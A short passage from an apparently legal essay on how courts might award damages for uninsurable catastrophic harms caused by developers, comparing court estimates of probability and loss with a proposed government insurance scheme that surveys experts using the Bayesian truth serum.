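His restriction helps a court decide which accidents are relevant, but the court still has to multiply their probability by the loss they would cause. The better defence of these damages is that the alternatives need the same numbers. Trout would have the government insure developers for a compulsory fee and estimate the likelihood of each disaster by surveying experts, using the Bayesian truth serum to reward honest answers. But a government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, without a similar check. Courts now leave uninsurable harm out of damages, which amounts to valuing it at zero. If a court did award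 damages of this kind, it should at least state the probability and the loss separately, so that a later court could correct one without reopening the other.
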